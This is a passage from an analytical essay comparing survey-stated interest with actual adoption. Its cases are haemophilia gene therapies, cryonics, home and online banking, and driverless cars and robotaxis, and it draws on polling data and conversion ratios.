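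Casgevy is also hard on patients. Before the edited cells are returned, chemotherapy destroys the old bone marrow, which can cause infertility, and recovery takes weeks in hospital. A survey could measure how many people this would put off if the interviewer described it, but Harris mentioned only therapy to correct the genes. Roctavian requires no chemotherapy, although patients need months of blood tests and often steroids to protect the liver. Casgevy is more gruelling but has sold far better, so the burden on patients can't explain the failure of the haemophilia therapies.

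The fading effect of Roctavian is a better explanation. Patients' factor VIII levels tend to fall in the years after the infusion, and BioPharma Dive lists doubts about how long the benefit lasts among the reasons for slow sales. Nobody knew before the trials how quickly the effect would fade, so respondents could not have allowed for it. Pollsters could have asked separately about an effect lasting five years, ten years or a lifetime, then used the answer that matched the trial results. Fading is probably not the whole explanation, however, because the effect of Hemgenix has lasted much better and its uptake has also been slow.

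Good rival drugs seem to me the most important reason haemophilia gene therapies have sold poorly. Hemlibra, which people with haemophilia A inject under the skin every one to four weeks, has been on sale in the United States since 2017 and prevents most bleeds. People with haemophilia B can use long-acting clotting factors. Drugs for sickle cell disease work less well, and the gene therapy for that disease is now selling. This evidence comes from only a handful of products, which also differ in how hard their makers tried to sell them.

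A survey can detect how a rival affects interest in a new technology only if respondents choose between the two, as women did between IVF and adoption in the 1978 Harris poll. From 2017, six years before the gene therapy Roctavian went on sale in the United States, researchers could have asked haemophilia patients to choose between Hemlibra and a one-time infusion. Harris could not have offered this choice in 1986 because no drug like Hemlibra existed.

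## Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of cooling a person's body soon after legal death and storing it at about −196°C, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The first preservation took place in 1967. Unlike the gene therapies that Harris asked about in 1986, cryonics was on sale when pollsters asked about it, so people who said they wanted it could have bought it. But no provider has revived anyone, and revival may never be possible.

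The Berlin company Tomorrow Biostasis promises to send a special ambulance and a medical team when a client dies, according to Fortune (2024). The team cools the body with ice and water, infuses it with a chemical that limits ice formation, and takes it to Switzerland for storage in liquid nitrogen. Some providers will preserve only the head. Customers arrange payment while they are alive, often through life insurance. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) puts the usual price at $25,000 to $300,000, compared with about $4,500 for a cremation.

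### What the surveys asked

*An Exploratory Survey Examining the Familiarity with and Attitudes Toward Cryonic Preservation* (Badger, 1998) is based on only 517 responses to a questionnaire on cryonics. An email newsletter about websites had twice invited its 80,000 or so subscribers to fill it in in September 1998. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards disagreeing that cryonics is "unnatural, selfish, and immoral". Badger did not ask whether they would sign up. The closest item stated that cryonics was exciting and that the respondent intended to look into it further. Badger reports "fairly solid agreement" with this, an average of 2.09 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). That figure must be a mistake, because even atheists, among the keenest groups, averaged 2.41. Badger's other results imply an overall average of about 2.9, close to "not sure".

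Gillett and colleagues advertised a survey on Craigslist in 36 American cities in July 2020, offering the chance to win a $100 gift card. They received 1,478 valid responses, mostly from people under 45. The advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", so it probably attracted people who were already interested. Approval was fairly high. When asked whether cryonics should be illegal, 4% agreed, 59% disagreed, and the rest were unsure. Three percent called it immoral.

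The same people gave very different answers about using it, depending on how much the question committed them to:

- 48% found it exciting and intended to look into it;
- 39% would be interested in talking to a provider about signing up;
- 20% had not signed up but were interested;
- 6% said they intended to have it when they died;
- about 1% intended to have it and had done anything about it, even telling their family.

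Swan (2019), in *Worldwide Cryonics Attitudes About the Body, Cryopreservation, and Revival*, surveyed 316 people in 2017 through cryonics mailing lists, forums and social media groups. The paper reports in one place that 70% were already enrolled with a provider, and in another that 88% were. Since most respondents had already enrolled by either figure, the survey can't measure how many of the public would sign up, but it is useful for describing those who have.

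Four surveys asked national samples about cryonics. *Attitudes and Acceptance Toward the Technology of Cryonics in Germany* (Kaiser, Gross and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,000 people aged 16 to 69. The questionnaire, *Representative population survey*, described cryonics in two sentences and gave no price or chance of success. In 2018 the polling company YouGov asked the British public whether they would have themselves cryonically preserved if money were no object. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) used a YouGov sample of 5,153 British adults. In YouGov's *Burials* (2019), 1,215 American adults chose what they would like done with their bodies from a list that included cryonics, burial and cremation.

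| Survey | Question | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues, Germany | Could you imagine having your body preserved this way? | 22% |
| YouGov, Britain | Would you have it, leaving money aside? | 13% |
| Waite and Spencer, Britain | Would you like to be frozen "so I can be revived centuries later"? | 13% |
| YouGov, United States | Which one of these would you like done with your body? | 3% |

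The share falls as the question gets closer to an actual choice, although the countries differ too. The 3% may be too high. The American list had seven possible answers, so if one respondent in ten had clicked at random, those clicks would account for about 1.4 percentage points, nearly half of the 3%.

### How many people have signed up

CryoComparisons, a website that compares providers, gives these figures for the three main ones.

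| Provider | Members | People preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Alcor (Arizona) | 1,442 | 248 |
| Cryonics Institute (Michigan) | 1,995 | 268 |
| Tomorrow Biostasis (Berlin) | at least 750 | 20 |
| Total | about 4,190 | 536 |

Other counts would bring the total slightly higher, to about 4,500. The Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members in December 2024, and Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* reported that Alcor had passed 1,500. Providers also define membership differently. Alcor counts only people who have completed all the legal and financial arrangements, and its magazine *Cryonics* (2018) warned that the definition used affects which provider has the most members.

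An older list of the Cryonics Institute's members by country suggests that about 70% are American. If that is still true and all of Alcor's members are American, about 3,000 Americans have signed up, or roughly 0.001% of adults. The 3% who chose cryonics in YouGov's survey represent about 8 million people, so the conversion ratio is about 0.0004, or one member for every 2,600 of them.

Gillett and colleagues calculated that only one in 6,774 of the Americans who intended to be preserved had made arrangements. But they counted members of cryonics organizations worldwide, and they estimated how many Americans intended to be preserved by applying a percentage from an unrepresentative sample to the whole population, including children.

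The true ratio could easily be two or three times higher than 0.0004, but it would still be far below Manski's lower limit of 0.5. Even if only 2% of Americans really favoured cryonics, which is about the bottom of the survey's margin of error, and every member in the world were American, the ratio would be about one in 1,200, nearly 600 times below that limit. In Britain, 13% of adults is about 7 million people, so fewer than one in 1,500 of them would have signed up even if every member in the world were British.

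The surveys were much better at predicting who would sign up. In both British surveys, men were about twice as likely as women to want cryonics. Men made up 81% of Swan's respondents and about three quarters of the people Alcor had preserved by the end of 2020. Waite and Spencer found non-religious people slightly more willing, and 68% of Swan's respondents described themselves as non-religious. Younger people were keener in Britain, and the typical Tomorrow Biostasis customer is between 30 and 40.

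### Why so few people sign up

#### Doubt that it works

Saul Kent, a prominent supporter of cryonics, argued in 1998 that it was a bad product that few people would buy until someone showed that it worked. Badger's survey gave his argument some support. Of nine things that might make respondents feel more favourable towards cryonics, the revival of a human being came first and a lower price second. Reviving a mouse or a dog would have had little effect.

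The British YouGov survey has the best evidence on how doubt about revival relates to willingness to be frozen. Of people who expected at least some of those already frozen to be revived, 48% said they would have the procedure, compared with 6% of those who did not. But only 14% of the public expected any revivals, and 70% expected none.

Doubt still can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying 48% by 14% gives nearly 7% of British adults, or about 3.5 million people, who expected some revivals and would have the procedure if money were no object, yet British membership is probably in the hundreds. In a survey summarised by the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, about 28% of American physicians thought some form of later revival was at least somewhat plausible. Members have doubts too, with 61% of Swan's respondents worried about whether revival was technically feasible.

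#### Cost and paperwork

In Gillett and colleagues' survey, 39% of respondents said they had not signed up for cryonics because it was too expensive, and 37% said they would be much more likely to sign up if it cost the same as cremation. But 40% guessed a price below $25,000, the bottom of the real range, so many would probably be more put off if they learned the price. Some costs are also easy to miss. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* reports that Cryonics Institute members who want a professional team waiting at their bedside pay an extra $27,500 to $48,000, plus $30,000 if the team carries out the procedure.

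A fair denominator would also leave out people who can't pay. *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* notes that in England and Wales anyone who can pay and make the arrangements may choose cryonics. If only one in 20 Americans who wanted cryonics could afford it, the conversion ratio would rise to about 0.008, which is still very low. Life insurance makes it affordable for many more than one in 20, particularly among the young. In YouGov's survey, 1% of Americans with incomes of at least $80,000 chose cryonics, compared with 4% of those with lower incomes.

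Signing up for cryonics involves burdensome paperwork. According to Alcor's *FAQ*, full members need approved funding, two witnesses from outside the family and, in the United States, a notarised will. In the survey by Gillett and colleagues, 23% said that signing up was too complex or that they didn't know how. In its magazine *Cryonics* (2022), Alcor announced changes to make signing up easier. It had 1,397 members at the end of 2021 and has since reached between 1,440 and a little over 1,500. Other things changed too, so this is weak evidence, but the old process does not seem to have held back large numbers of people.

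#### Family opposition

About 45% of the people Gillett and colleagues surveyed worried that their loved ones would not be with them when they were revived, and 29% said they would be much more likely to sign up if their loved ones did. Only 5% gave social stigma as a reason for not signing up. Among Swan's respondents, most of whom had enrolled, just 23% had their family's full support. Lack of support evidently doesn't stop everyone from enrolling, but Swan's survey would have missed most of the people it did stop.

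#### Delay

The median age in the survey by Gillett and colleagues was 33, and someone that age can sincerely intend to be preserved but see no hurry. About 18% said they could sign up later. Current membership may therefore understate how many respondents will eventually do so.

Deaths provide a check on this, because people can't put off signing up after they die. About 3 million Americans die each year, most of them old. In YouGov's survey, 1% of Americans aged 55 or over chose cryonics. If everyone who made that choice were preserved, providers would preserve about 30,000 Americans a year. The three main providers have preserved 536 people from all countries since the 1970s. Some people presumably meant to sign up but died first, so their delay had the same effect as refusing.

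#### Samples that attract the interested

How respondents are recruited matters less than might be expected. In the Craigslist survey, 20% were interested in cryonics, close to the 22% in a representative sample of Germans who could imagine it. Another figure from the Craigslist survey, the 6% who intended to be preserved, is twice the 3% in YouGov's American survey, so self-selection might have doubled it. Recruitment matters much more for surveys of enthusiasts, such as Swan's or the one described in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, whose 2,565 respondents belonged to an online community with two founders who publicly advocate cryonics.

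Lack of awareness doesn't explain much more. In Australia, 31% of people had heard of cryonics in 2020, according to the DeathTech Research Team's *Future Cemetery Survey 2020 Summary* (2020), as had 75% of the Americans whom Gillett and colleagues surveyed. Leaving out people who had never heard of it would at most roughly triple the conversion ratio.

### Whether people wanted what was on sale

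Many people who said yes may have been endorsing something that does not exist. Waite and Spencer's statement included being "revived centuries later", whereas a provider can sell only storage and a chance of revival that nobody can estimate well. Suppose a woman would pay $200,000 for certain revival but thinks the chance is 5%. If she simply multiplies the two, cryonics is worth $10,000 to her, which is less than the cheapest option costs. She could truthfully agree with Waite and Spencer's statement and never join. Gallup's 1978 question about IVF also told people to assume success, but IVF later became a working treatment and cryonics has not.

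On this view, the conversion ratio is not evidence that respondents misjudged themselves, because its two numbers refer to different products. This explains the British answers well. It works less well for the 6% of respondents in the survey by Gillett and colleagues who said they intended to have cryonics, even after reading a description that called it experimental and revival hypothetical. Of these people, 81% had taken no step towards it.

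Many cryonics supporters would blame inertia when people don't sign up. The Cryonics Society reports that only about 55% of respondents had fully signed up in a survey drawn largely from online cryonics communities, and it suggests that providers are losing members to paperwork and inertia. In a survey by Gillett and colleagues, 49% of respondents said they had not signed up because they had never thought about it until then.

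But if about 55% of the enthusiasts have signed up, inertia seems to reduce membership among people who really want cryonics by a factor of about two, while stated willingness exceeds membership by a factor of more than a thousand. The 55% is probably too high, since members have more reason to stay in these communities and answer surveys. Inertia is also likely to be stronger among people with a mild interest. Still, inertia that stops more than 999 in 1,000 of the people who say yes is hard to tell apart from not wanting cryonics very much. Most of the stated willingness was probably a mild liking for the idea of revival, plus some careless answers and ordinary hypothetical bias.

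A better survey could separate these explanations by stating the chance that cryonics works, which none of the questions above did. Researchers could tell different groups that the chance is 1%, 10% or 50%, state the price, and ask how likely people were to sign up within a year. If almost no one in the 1% group were willing, the low membership would match what people wanted. If several percent were, researchers could offer to complete the paperwork on the spot and see how many accepted.

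A successful revival would be a stronger test. If doubt is the main obstacle, the British figures suggest that willingness would rise from 13% towards 48%, and membership should rise much faster. The 48% may be too high, however, because people who already expect revivals probably like the idea more than people who would have to be convinced.

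## Home banking and online banking

Most people eventually adopted home banking, but for its first fifteen years it looked like a failure similar to cryonics, which has stayed a rare purchase for more than fifty years.

Home banking means checking balances, moving money and paying bills without visiting a branch. Banks in the United States and Britain began trials in the late 1970s. During the 1980s they offered it by telephone, through terminals connected to televisions, and on home computers. Only the telephone services attracted many customers. From the mid-1990s banks moved their services to the web and later to mobile phones, which are now the normal way to bank. Surveys in the 1980s greatly overestimated how many people would use home banking within a few years, and some surveys in the 1990s underestimated how many would use it two decades later.

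### The services of the 1980s

In the early 1980s several companies jointly paid for a study of home banking and shopping. Researchers showed people a simulated service in a theatre, and their reactions led to forecasts that a majority of consumers would readily subscribe. *When Media Are New* (Carey and Elton, 2010), a history of how people take up new media, reports that a number of large corporations used the results to develop and launch services, but the public showed very little interest.

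The study was proprietary, and its exact questions and percentages do not seem to be publicly available. The same is true of most early research on home banking, so the public record for the 1980s consists mainly of forecasts. Few people checked such forecasts at the time. Klopfenstein (1989), in *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services*, noted how little research had been published on past technology forecasts.

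The surviving forecasts were far too high. In the early 1980s, companies expected between 4 million and 25 million American households to have videotex, which sent pages of text and graphics to a screen in the home and often included banking. Carey (1991), in *The Market for New Residential Services*, put the actual number at about one million in December 1990.

Forecasts for home banking were no better. In 1983, Time's *Financial institutions rush to provide home services* reported a Booz Allen & Hamilton consultant's estimate that the industry would bring in as much as $2.6 billion in 1995. Chemical Bank in New York was then charging $12 a month for Pronto, its new home-computer service. At that price, revenues of $2.6 billion would have required about 18 million subscribers. In autumn 1995, about 0.2% of American adults, or fewer than 400,000 people, banked by computer (Carey, 1995, *The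 Future of Electronic Banking*).

#### How many people could have used it

In early 1985 the trade newspaper American Banker counted users by asking banks how many identification codes they had issued. Tyson's *Home Bank Customers Grow to About 44,000* reported 21,000 users at Chemical Bank, 16,000 at Bank of America, and no more than about a thousand at any other bank. If half of the 87 million or so American households would have subscribed, as the theatre study suggested, the conversion ratio was about 0.001.

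That denominator is too large, because most households had no way to connect. *Information Technologies in the Home* (Baer, 1984) reported that 9% of American households had a computer in 1983 and that only 7% of the home computers sold that year had a modem, the device that connected them to a telephone line. If 7% of the 12.4 million home computers expected to be in use by the end of 1984 had a modem, the 44,000 users were about 5% of that group of about 870,000, and the ratio would be 0.1. Limiting the denominator to customers of the 22 institutions with a full service would raise the ratio further, but nobody seems to have counted them.

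A computer owner asked in the theatre could say yes without considering the costs. Viewtron, a videotex service in Florida that included banking, required a $600 terminal that had no other use. Subscribers also paid $12 a month, a dollar an hour for the telephone connection and sometimes $15 a month for a second line so that callers could still reach them. Time put the monthly total at up to $30. By early 1985 Viewtron had about 3,200 to 3,500 subscribers, of whom fewer than 1,000 used it for banking. It closed in 1986, after costing its two backers more than $50 million.

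Chemical Bank's Pronto service had 16,000 households in early 1985 and was adding more than 1,200 a month, which would have taken it past 30,000 within a year. But when the bank ended the service, five years after launching it, *Time* put the number of subscribers at 25,000. Either new sign-ups had slowed sharply or many customers had left. *When Media Are New* describes a novelty effect, in which people use a new service more in the first weeks than later, and recommends trials long enough for this to wear off.

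In a 1983 survey that Baer cites, only 5% of people interested in buying a home computer mentioned home banking as an intended use, compared with 2% of people who had bought one. Prospective buyers can also overstate their interest in uses that sound sensible. In the same survey, 53% of them mentioned managing the household budget, compared with 27% of buyers, while 21% mentioned games, compared with 41% of buyers. The two groups were different people, so part of the gap may reflect who went on to buy.

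#### Why nobody corrected the forecasts

Forecasters also had reasons to keep the numbers high. Companies that wanted to launch a service usually paid for the forecast and used it to persuade investors as well as to plan. *When Media Are New* reports several cases in which a sponsor suppressed a study with a conservative result. Some of the overprediction therefore came from the people who chose which surveys to commission and publish, not from the respondents.

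Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, made the more basic objection that most forecasting methods assume the new service will succeed and estimate only how large it will become. If a service has a one in ten chance of catching on and would then attract 20 million households, a forecast of 20 million will be wrong nine times in ten, however good the estimate of its eventual size. Elton dismissed surveys of potential users, finding "no evidence to suggest that these have any value at all".

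This claim is too strong for products people already know, because Armstrong and colleagues found that purchase intentions improved forecasts of car sales. It does fairly describe the theatre study.

### The surveys of the mid-1990s

By the mid-1990s pollsters were asking better-informed people. American Banker commissioned a yearly Gallup survey of bank customers. Its article *Consumer interest in home banking poses puzzle for banks* reported that in 1994 more than 40% of respondents had a home computer and that a majority of those were interested in banking with it. Its *In Rush to the Net, Most PC Owners Bypass Banks* reported that in a later round, probably from 1996, 52% of computer owners were very or somewhat interested. About 2% of American households were banking by computer at the time.

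Forecasters had evidently stopped taking such answers at face value. Forrester Research and SRI Consulting, among others, expected no more than 10% of households to bank by computer within four or five years. This time the forecasts were too low. Just under 20% of households were banking by computer by 2001, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances.

The table compares later use with the interest Gallup found. If 52% of the 40% with computers were interested, about 21% of bank customers were. The 1998 figure comes from the seven million households reported in *When Media Are New*, and the 2005 and 2013 figures come from Pew Research Center surveys.

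| Year | Americans banking online | Ratio to the 21% who were interested |
|---|---|---|
| About 1996 | 2% of households | 0.1 |
| 1998 | 7% of households | 0.3 |
| 2001 | Just under 20% of households | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 25% of adults | 1.2 |
| 2013 | 51% of adults | 2.4 |

The same survey answer at first overpredicted use tenfold, then was about right, and later was less than half of the actual figure. Much of the later rise came from people who had no computer at the time of the Gallup survey, whom this calculation counts as uninterested. Pew found that 44% of internet users banked online in 2005 and 61% in 2013, about 0.85 and 1.2 times the 52% of computer owners who had been interested. Interest among computer owners therefore predicted eventual use among internet users fairly well, but only after roughly a decade.

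In 1996 the polling company MORI interviewed 1,017 British adults for ICL, a computer company that sold systems to banks. MORI's *Consumers' Attitudes to Home Finance and Technology* asked whether and when they expected to use a banking service through their television or computer. Thirteen per cent expected to within two years and 31% within five, up from 10% and 24% in 1995. In 2007, when Britain's Office for National Statistics began its yearly series on internet banking, 30% of adults used it. Adoption therefore reached roughly the level respondents had predicted for 2001, but about six years late.

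Use of online banking rose further, to 56% in 2015, 73% in 2019 and 76% in 2020. Americans moved from computers to phones. In 2013 Pew found that 32% of adults banked by phone, and by 2023 a federal survey found that 48% of households with an account banked mainly through a phone app.

### People who said no

MORI also found that, among people who had heard of the internet, only 17% agreed that they were interested in using it for banking, while 65% disagreed. Another question offered two statements about branches, and 62% chose the one saying they had always used a branch and did not see themselves changing. A bank that treated these answers as a forecast would have concluded that most of the country would never bank online.

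In a 1995 survey that Carey cites, 57% of American computer users trusted banking by computer, but only 5% trusted sending a credit card number over the internet. Times Mirror Center's *Technology and On-Line Use 1995 Topline* (1995) includes 78 people who had bought something online, and about half of them had worried at least a little about the safety of their card number. People who worried more had presumably not bought anything, so this shows only that some worried people went ahead.

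No study seems to have followed the refusers of the 1990s to see how many changed their minds. The British figures allow a rough estimate for 2019:

1. About 36% of the adults of 2019 had been under 16 in 1996 or not yet born. If nine in ten of them banked online, they account for about 32 of the 73 percentage points.
2. The other 41 points came from the 64% who were already adults in 1996. About 64% of these older people therefore banked online.
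3. The refusers in MORI's survey were 58% of all adults, once people who had never heard of the internet are included in the total. Refusers were probably older on average, and more of them had died by 2019, so suppose they were half of the survivors.
4. If every one of the other survivors banked online, 28% of the refusers must have done so too. If 80% of the others did, 48% of the refusers did.

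So between a quarter and a half of the refusers had probably changed their minds. This is well above the 10% of people in the PHAROS study who took the Huntington's test after planning not to, although the bank customers had more than twice as long to reconsider.

The survey also failed less badly on this estimate. Under Manski's assumptions, people who say they won't do something have a less than even chance of doing it. Even if everyone else had been certain to bank online, the 58% who refused would have kept uptake below about 71%. Britain passed that level in 2019, but the estimated 64% among people who were adults in 1996 is still below it. MORI's respondents may have predicted their own behaviour reasonably well. Much of the error came from applying their answers to a later population, which included millions of people who had been children in 1996 and had never been in the habit of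 using branches.

Elton's judgment of surveys also seems too harsh when they are used to predict who will adopt a technology. In 1996, 37% of people under 35 said they would be happy to give up their bank branch for something more convenient, compared with 15% of those aged 55 and over. Younger British adults have been more likely than older ones to bank online ever since.

### Why use caught up

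#### Computers and modems

People needed a computer, a modem and later an internet connection before they could bank online, and they bought these things for other reasons. Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1994) found a computer in nearly one in three American homes and a modem in 12%. Sixteen months later the figures were 36% and 20%. Computer owners also tended to be more interested in online banking. Among British people who had heard of the internet, 50% of those with a home computer said they were not interested in using the internet for banking, compared with 75% of those without any computer.

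In 1995 a fifth of Americans had a modem at home, but only 0.2% banked by computer, or about one in 100 of those with a modem. Few banks offered home banking. Of roughly 10,000 American banks, Carey counted 19 that offered it through an online service that autumn, plus seven through financial software and seven through their own programs.

Telephone banking is the best evidence on what held computer banking back. It offered most of the same services, and Carey judged its menus harder to use. Yet about 38% of Americans used it in 1995, nearly 200 times as many as banked by computer, so people evidently had no great objection to banking from home. The two main differences were that 95% of households already had a telephone and that telephone banking was free. It is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

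Forecasts that took the equipment for granted could also be far too low. In the early 1980s, AT&T commissioned a forecast from McKinsey, which put the market for mobile phones in 2000 at 900,000 subscribers. The United States alone had 106 million that year. *When Media Are New* suggests that the analysts thought of the phone mainly as something for emergencies. Anyone who made that assumption would have had little reason to predict mobile banking.

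#### Price

Banks first saw home banking as a source of profit and charged $10 to $15 a month. The most likely early customers were well-off people who kept large balances and paid nothing for other bank services. Some of them resented paying to do work that saved the bank money. Similarly, some banks had already charged customers to use automated teller machines while counter service was free, and customers went back to the counter.

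Citibank dropped its home banking fee in the mid-1990s, and other banks followed. In 1995 Carey could not yet tell whether this had increased use, but *When Media Are New* dates the faster growth from that point. The web was spreading in the same years, so the effect of price is hard to isolate. Still, the fee plausibly slowed growth because it put off the richest customers, and respondents who said they were interested had not agreed to pay it.

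#### Risk and reliability

Respondents could not have allowed for the mistakes that early services made. Carey reports errors in 1 to 2% of bills paid by computer, partly because banks had to print and post a cheque whenever the recipient could not take electronic payment. The average household paid 14 bills a month, so it could expect an error every four to seven months. Late payments are annoying enough that a few would drive many people back to paper. Services that used a television also lacked privacy, because other people in the living room could see the screen.

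These problems shrank as more businesses accepted electronic payments and people moved to their own computers and phones. Perceived risk probably fell too, as customers saw friends and relatives bank online without losing money. A survey in 1996 could not measure how much people would fear the internet after ten years of using it for other things.

Experience with cash machines may also have helped. In MORI's survey, 36% of regular cash machine users were prepared to stop using the branch, compared with 13% of people who rarely used the machines. Carey argues that the machines got people used to banking without a teller, but people who liked technology may simply have been more willing both to use the machines and to give up the branch.

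#### Closing branches

British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015, over half of the network. Someone who told MORI in 1996 that they would always use a branch was assuming there would be one. MORI gave respondents no alternative to compare, so they could not take into account a 40-minute bus ride to the nearest counter.

Closures can't explain most of the growth in online banking, however. By 2015, 56% of British adults already banked online. In the United States the number of branches kept rising until about 2009, by which time tens of millions of Americans had switched. Closures probably matter most for the last people to switch, including many who had most firmly refused. Banks also closed branches partly because customers had stopped coming, so the move to online banking contributed to closures too.

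#### Banks' defaults

Banks had a strong reason to move customers out of branches. In the mid-1990s, a transaction cost an average of $1.07 with a teller and 27 cents at a cash machine, according to Carey. Citibank had once barred customers with low balances from using tellers at one branch, but withdrew the policy after bad publicity.

Removing the effort of signing up worked better. A Pronto customer had to buy equipment, enrol, pay a monthly fee and load special software. Internet News' *Online Banking a Growing Trend* describes a later arrangement in which customers did not have to open an online account. Any account holder with an internet connection could go to the bank's website and switch on the service with their existing account number and PIN.

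This resembles the difference between inviting people for a cystic fibrosis test by letter and offering it in person. But a clinic can only make the test easier to accept, whereas a bank can also make online banking harder to refuse, by charging for paper statements or offering some transactions only online. Customers can therefore end up banking online without ever deciding it is a good idea.

Asking people whether they would "use" online banking is ambiguous because the meaning of "use" can change. In 1996 it probably meant choosing online banking over the branch. By 2020 the official figure included people who had checked a balance on a phone because the branch had shut. Someone could truthfully have said no in 1996 and still been counted as a user in 2020, and a survey of the banks' plans would have predicted that better than any survey of their customers.

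## Driverless cars and chatbots

Use of online banking took until about 2001 to match the level of interest that Gallup had found in the mid-1990s. Use of driverless cars is still far below early interest. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), 48% of American adults said they would ride in a driverless car if they had the chance. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) put the share who said they had done so at 5%.

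Americans have grown more worried about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021, but many use chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults use one.

### What people said about driverless cars

Willingness seems to have fallen after 2014. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes toward driverless vehicles* put it at 44% in 2017, and its *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* put it at 37% in 2021. But Pew reworded the question between those two surveys and warned readers not to compare the results directly, so the new wording may explain some or all of the drop from 44% to 37%.

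Other pollsters asked about robotaxis, driverless taxis hailed with an app. More than a third of Americans told Motional (2021), a company that develops driverless cars, that they would use one when it became available. In July 2025 Marist Poll found 45% likely to try one. Only Gallup repeated its question exactly. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 19% of respondents would own or lease a driverless car, the same share as in 2018.

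| Survey | Question | Share saying yes | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2014 | Would you ride in one, given the chance? | 48% | First survey |
| Pew Research Center, 2017 | Would you ride in one, given the chance? | 44% | Similar to 2014 |
| Pew Research Center, 2021 | Would you want to ride in one, given the chance? | 37% | Changed since 2017 |
| Marist Poll, 2025 | Are you likely to try a self-driving taxi? | 45% | Different question |
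| James, 2018 and 2025 | Would you own or lease one? | 19% both times | Matched |
| Bishop, 2026 | Would you be at least somewhat comfortable riding in one? | 23% | Different question |

The sharp drop in the 2026 figure may partly reflect the change in question, since comfort is a stricter test than willingness. People can dislike the idea of a driverless car and still try one out of curiosity. In 2017, 37% of those who said they would ride in one gave a love of technology or the novelty of the experience as their reason.

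In Pew's 2021 survey, 37% of respondents would ride in a driverless car, but only 26% thought widespread use of the cars would be good for society, while 44% thought it would be bad and 29% were unsure. Gallup found the reverse for IVF in 1978, when approval was higher than willingness. The two answers in Pew's survey were closely linked, since 86% of those who thought driverless cars were a good idea would ride in one and 89% of those who thought they were a bad idea would not. These two groups account for about 27 of the 37 percentage points who would ride. The other ten must come from the unsure, about a third of whom would ride.

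### Robotaxi use in 2026

Pew's question assumed a chance to ride in a driverless car that most Americans have not had. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the main American robotaxi service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. Dividing 5% by 48% gives a conversion ratio of 0.1, but most of the 48% could not have hailed a robotaxi.

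Even the 5% is uncertain, because Gallup found in October 2025 that 10% had ridden in a driverless car. Gallup asked whether people had ever done so, while Pew Research Center (2026) asked "Do you ever ride", to which someone who rode once on holiday might answer no. Pew also specified a car "without a driver". Some of Gallup's respondents may have counted a partly automated car with a person at the wheel, much as one man in the 2017 survey explained his reluctance by describing a test drive in a Tesla.

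Waymo opened to the public in Los Angeles in November 2024. Between February and May 2026, the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County about how they had travelled in the past year. Five per cent had used a driverless taxi, and 28% had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. But according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*, Waymo does not serve the San Fernando Valley, the San Gabriel Valley or most of the rest of the county.

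The table compares that 5% with the 52% of urban Americans who said in 2014 that they would ride. It relies on a guess that a third of the county's residents live where Waymo operates, and it assumes that all the riders live there and that users of Uber and Lyft are spread evenly across the county.

| Denominator | Uptake | Conversion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All county residents | 5% | 0.1 |
| Residents of the served area | 15% | 0.3 |
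| Residents of the served area who use Uber or Lyft | 54% | 1.0 |

The middle row fits the survey question best, because people who never take taxis still have the chance to ride. Its ratio is below the minimum of 0.5 that Manski's bounds allow. It would reach 0.5 only if fewer than about a fifth of the county's people lived in the served area, which is possible. The bottom row is useful because a resident can be willing to ride in a robotaxi but rarely need a taxi of any kind. In Los Angeles 91% of people travel by private car, and Pew's question did not ask how often people took taxis.

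San Francisco residents seemed keener from the start. Waymo's *The Results Are In* describes a 2020 survey in which 62% of nearly 1,000 respondents said they would ride in an automated car that day. Waymo had invited them to take part, so they were probably more interested than their neighbours. By June 2025 Waymo had 27% of the city's market, according to figures from the data company YipitData reported in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). Market share doesn't show how many people ride, so it can't be used to work out what proportion of the 62% became riders, but it does rule out the possibility that hardly any of them meant it.

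The surveys again predicted fairly well who would adopt. Under-50s and graduates were more willing to ride in 2017 and 2021, and riders in Los Angeles were disproportionately graduates and people aged 18 to 39. Asking about buying would have been less useful. ASU News' *Forecasting the future of mobility* (2020) reported that 43% of respondents to a 2019 survey of the Phoenix area would never buy an autonomous vehicle, but Waymo sells rides there rather than cars.

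### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive about the technology than people who have not. J.D. Power (2024), a market research company, found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general public who had not ridden. In Pew's 2026 survey, 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car.

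These gaps may exist because people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to ride in them. Pew's figures imply that about 29% of very comfortable adults have ridden in one, compared with 3% of everyone else. That pattern would appear if riding reassured people, or if it had no effect and comfortable people rode first.

Better evidence would come from asking the same people before and after a first ride. The closest is a 2023 J.D. Power study, which asked riders how their trust had changed. During a ride, 47% said they gained trust, 51% kept the high level they already had and 2% lost some. So about half of the riders had little scepticism to overcome. The other half had to remember how they felt beforehand, and arriving safely may have changed how they remembered it.

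People can ride in driverless cars without feeling very comfortable. Six in ten riders in Pew's survey did not describe themselves as very comfortable, but the survey included only about 250 riders, so that share could be off by six points or more.

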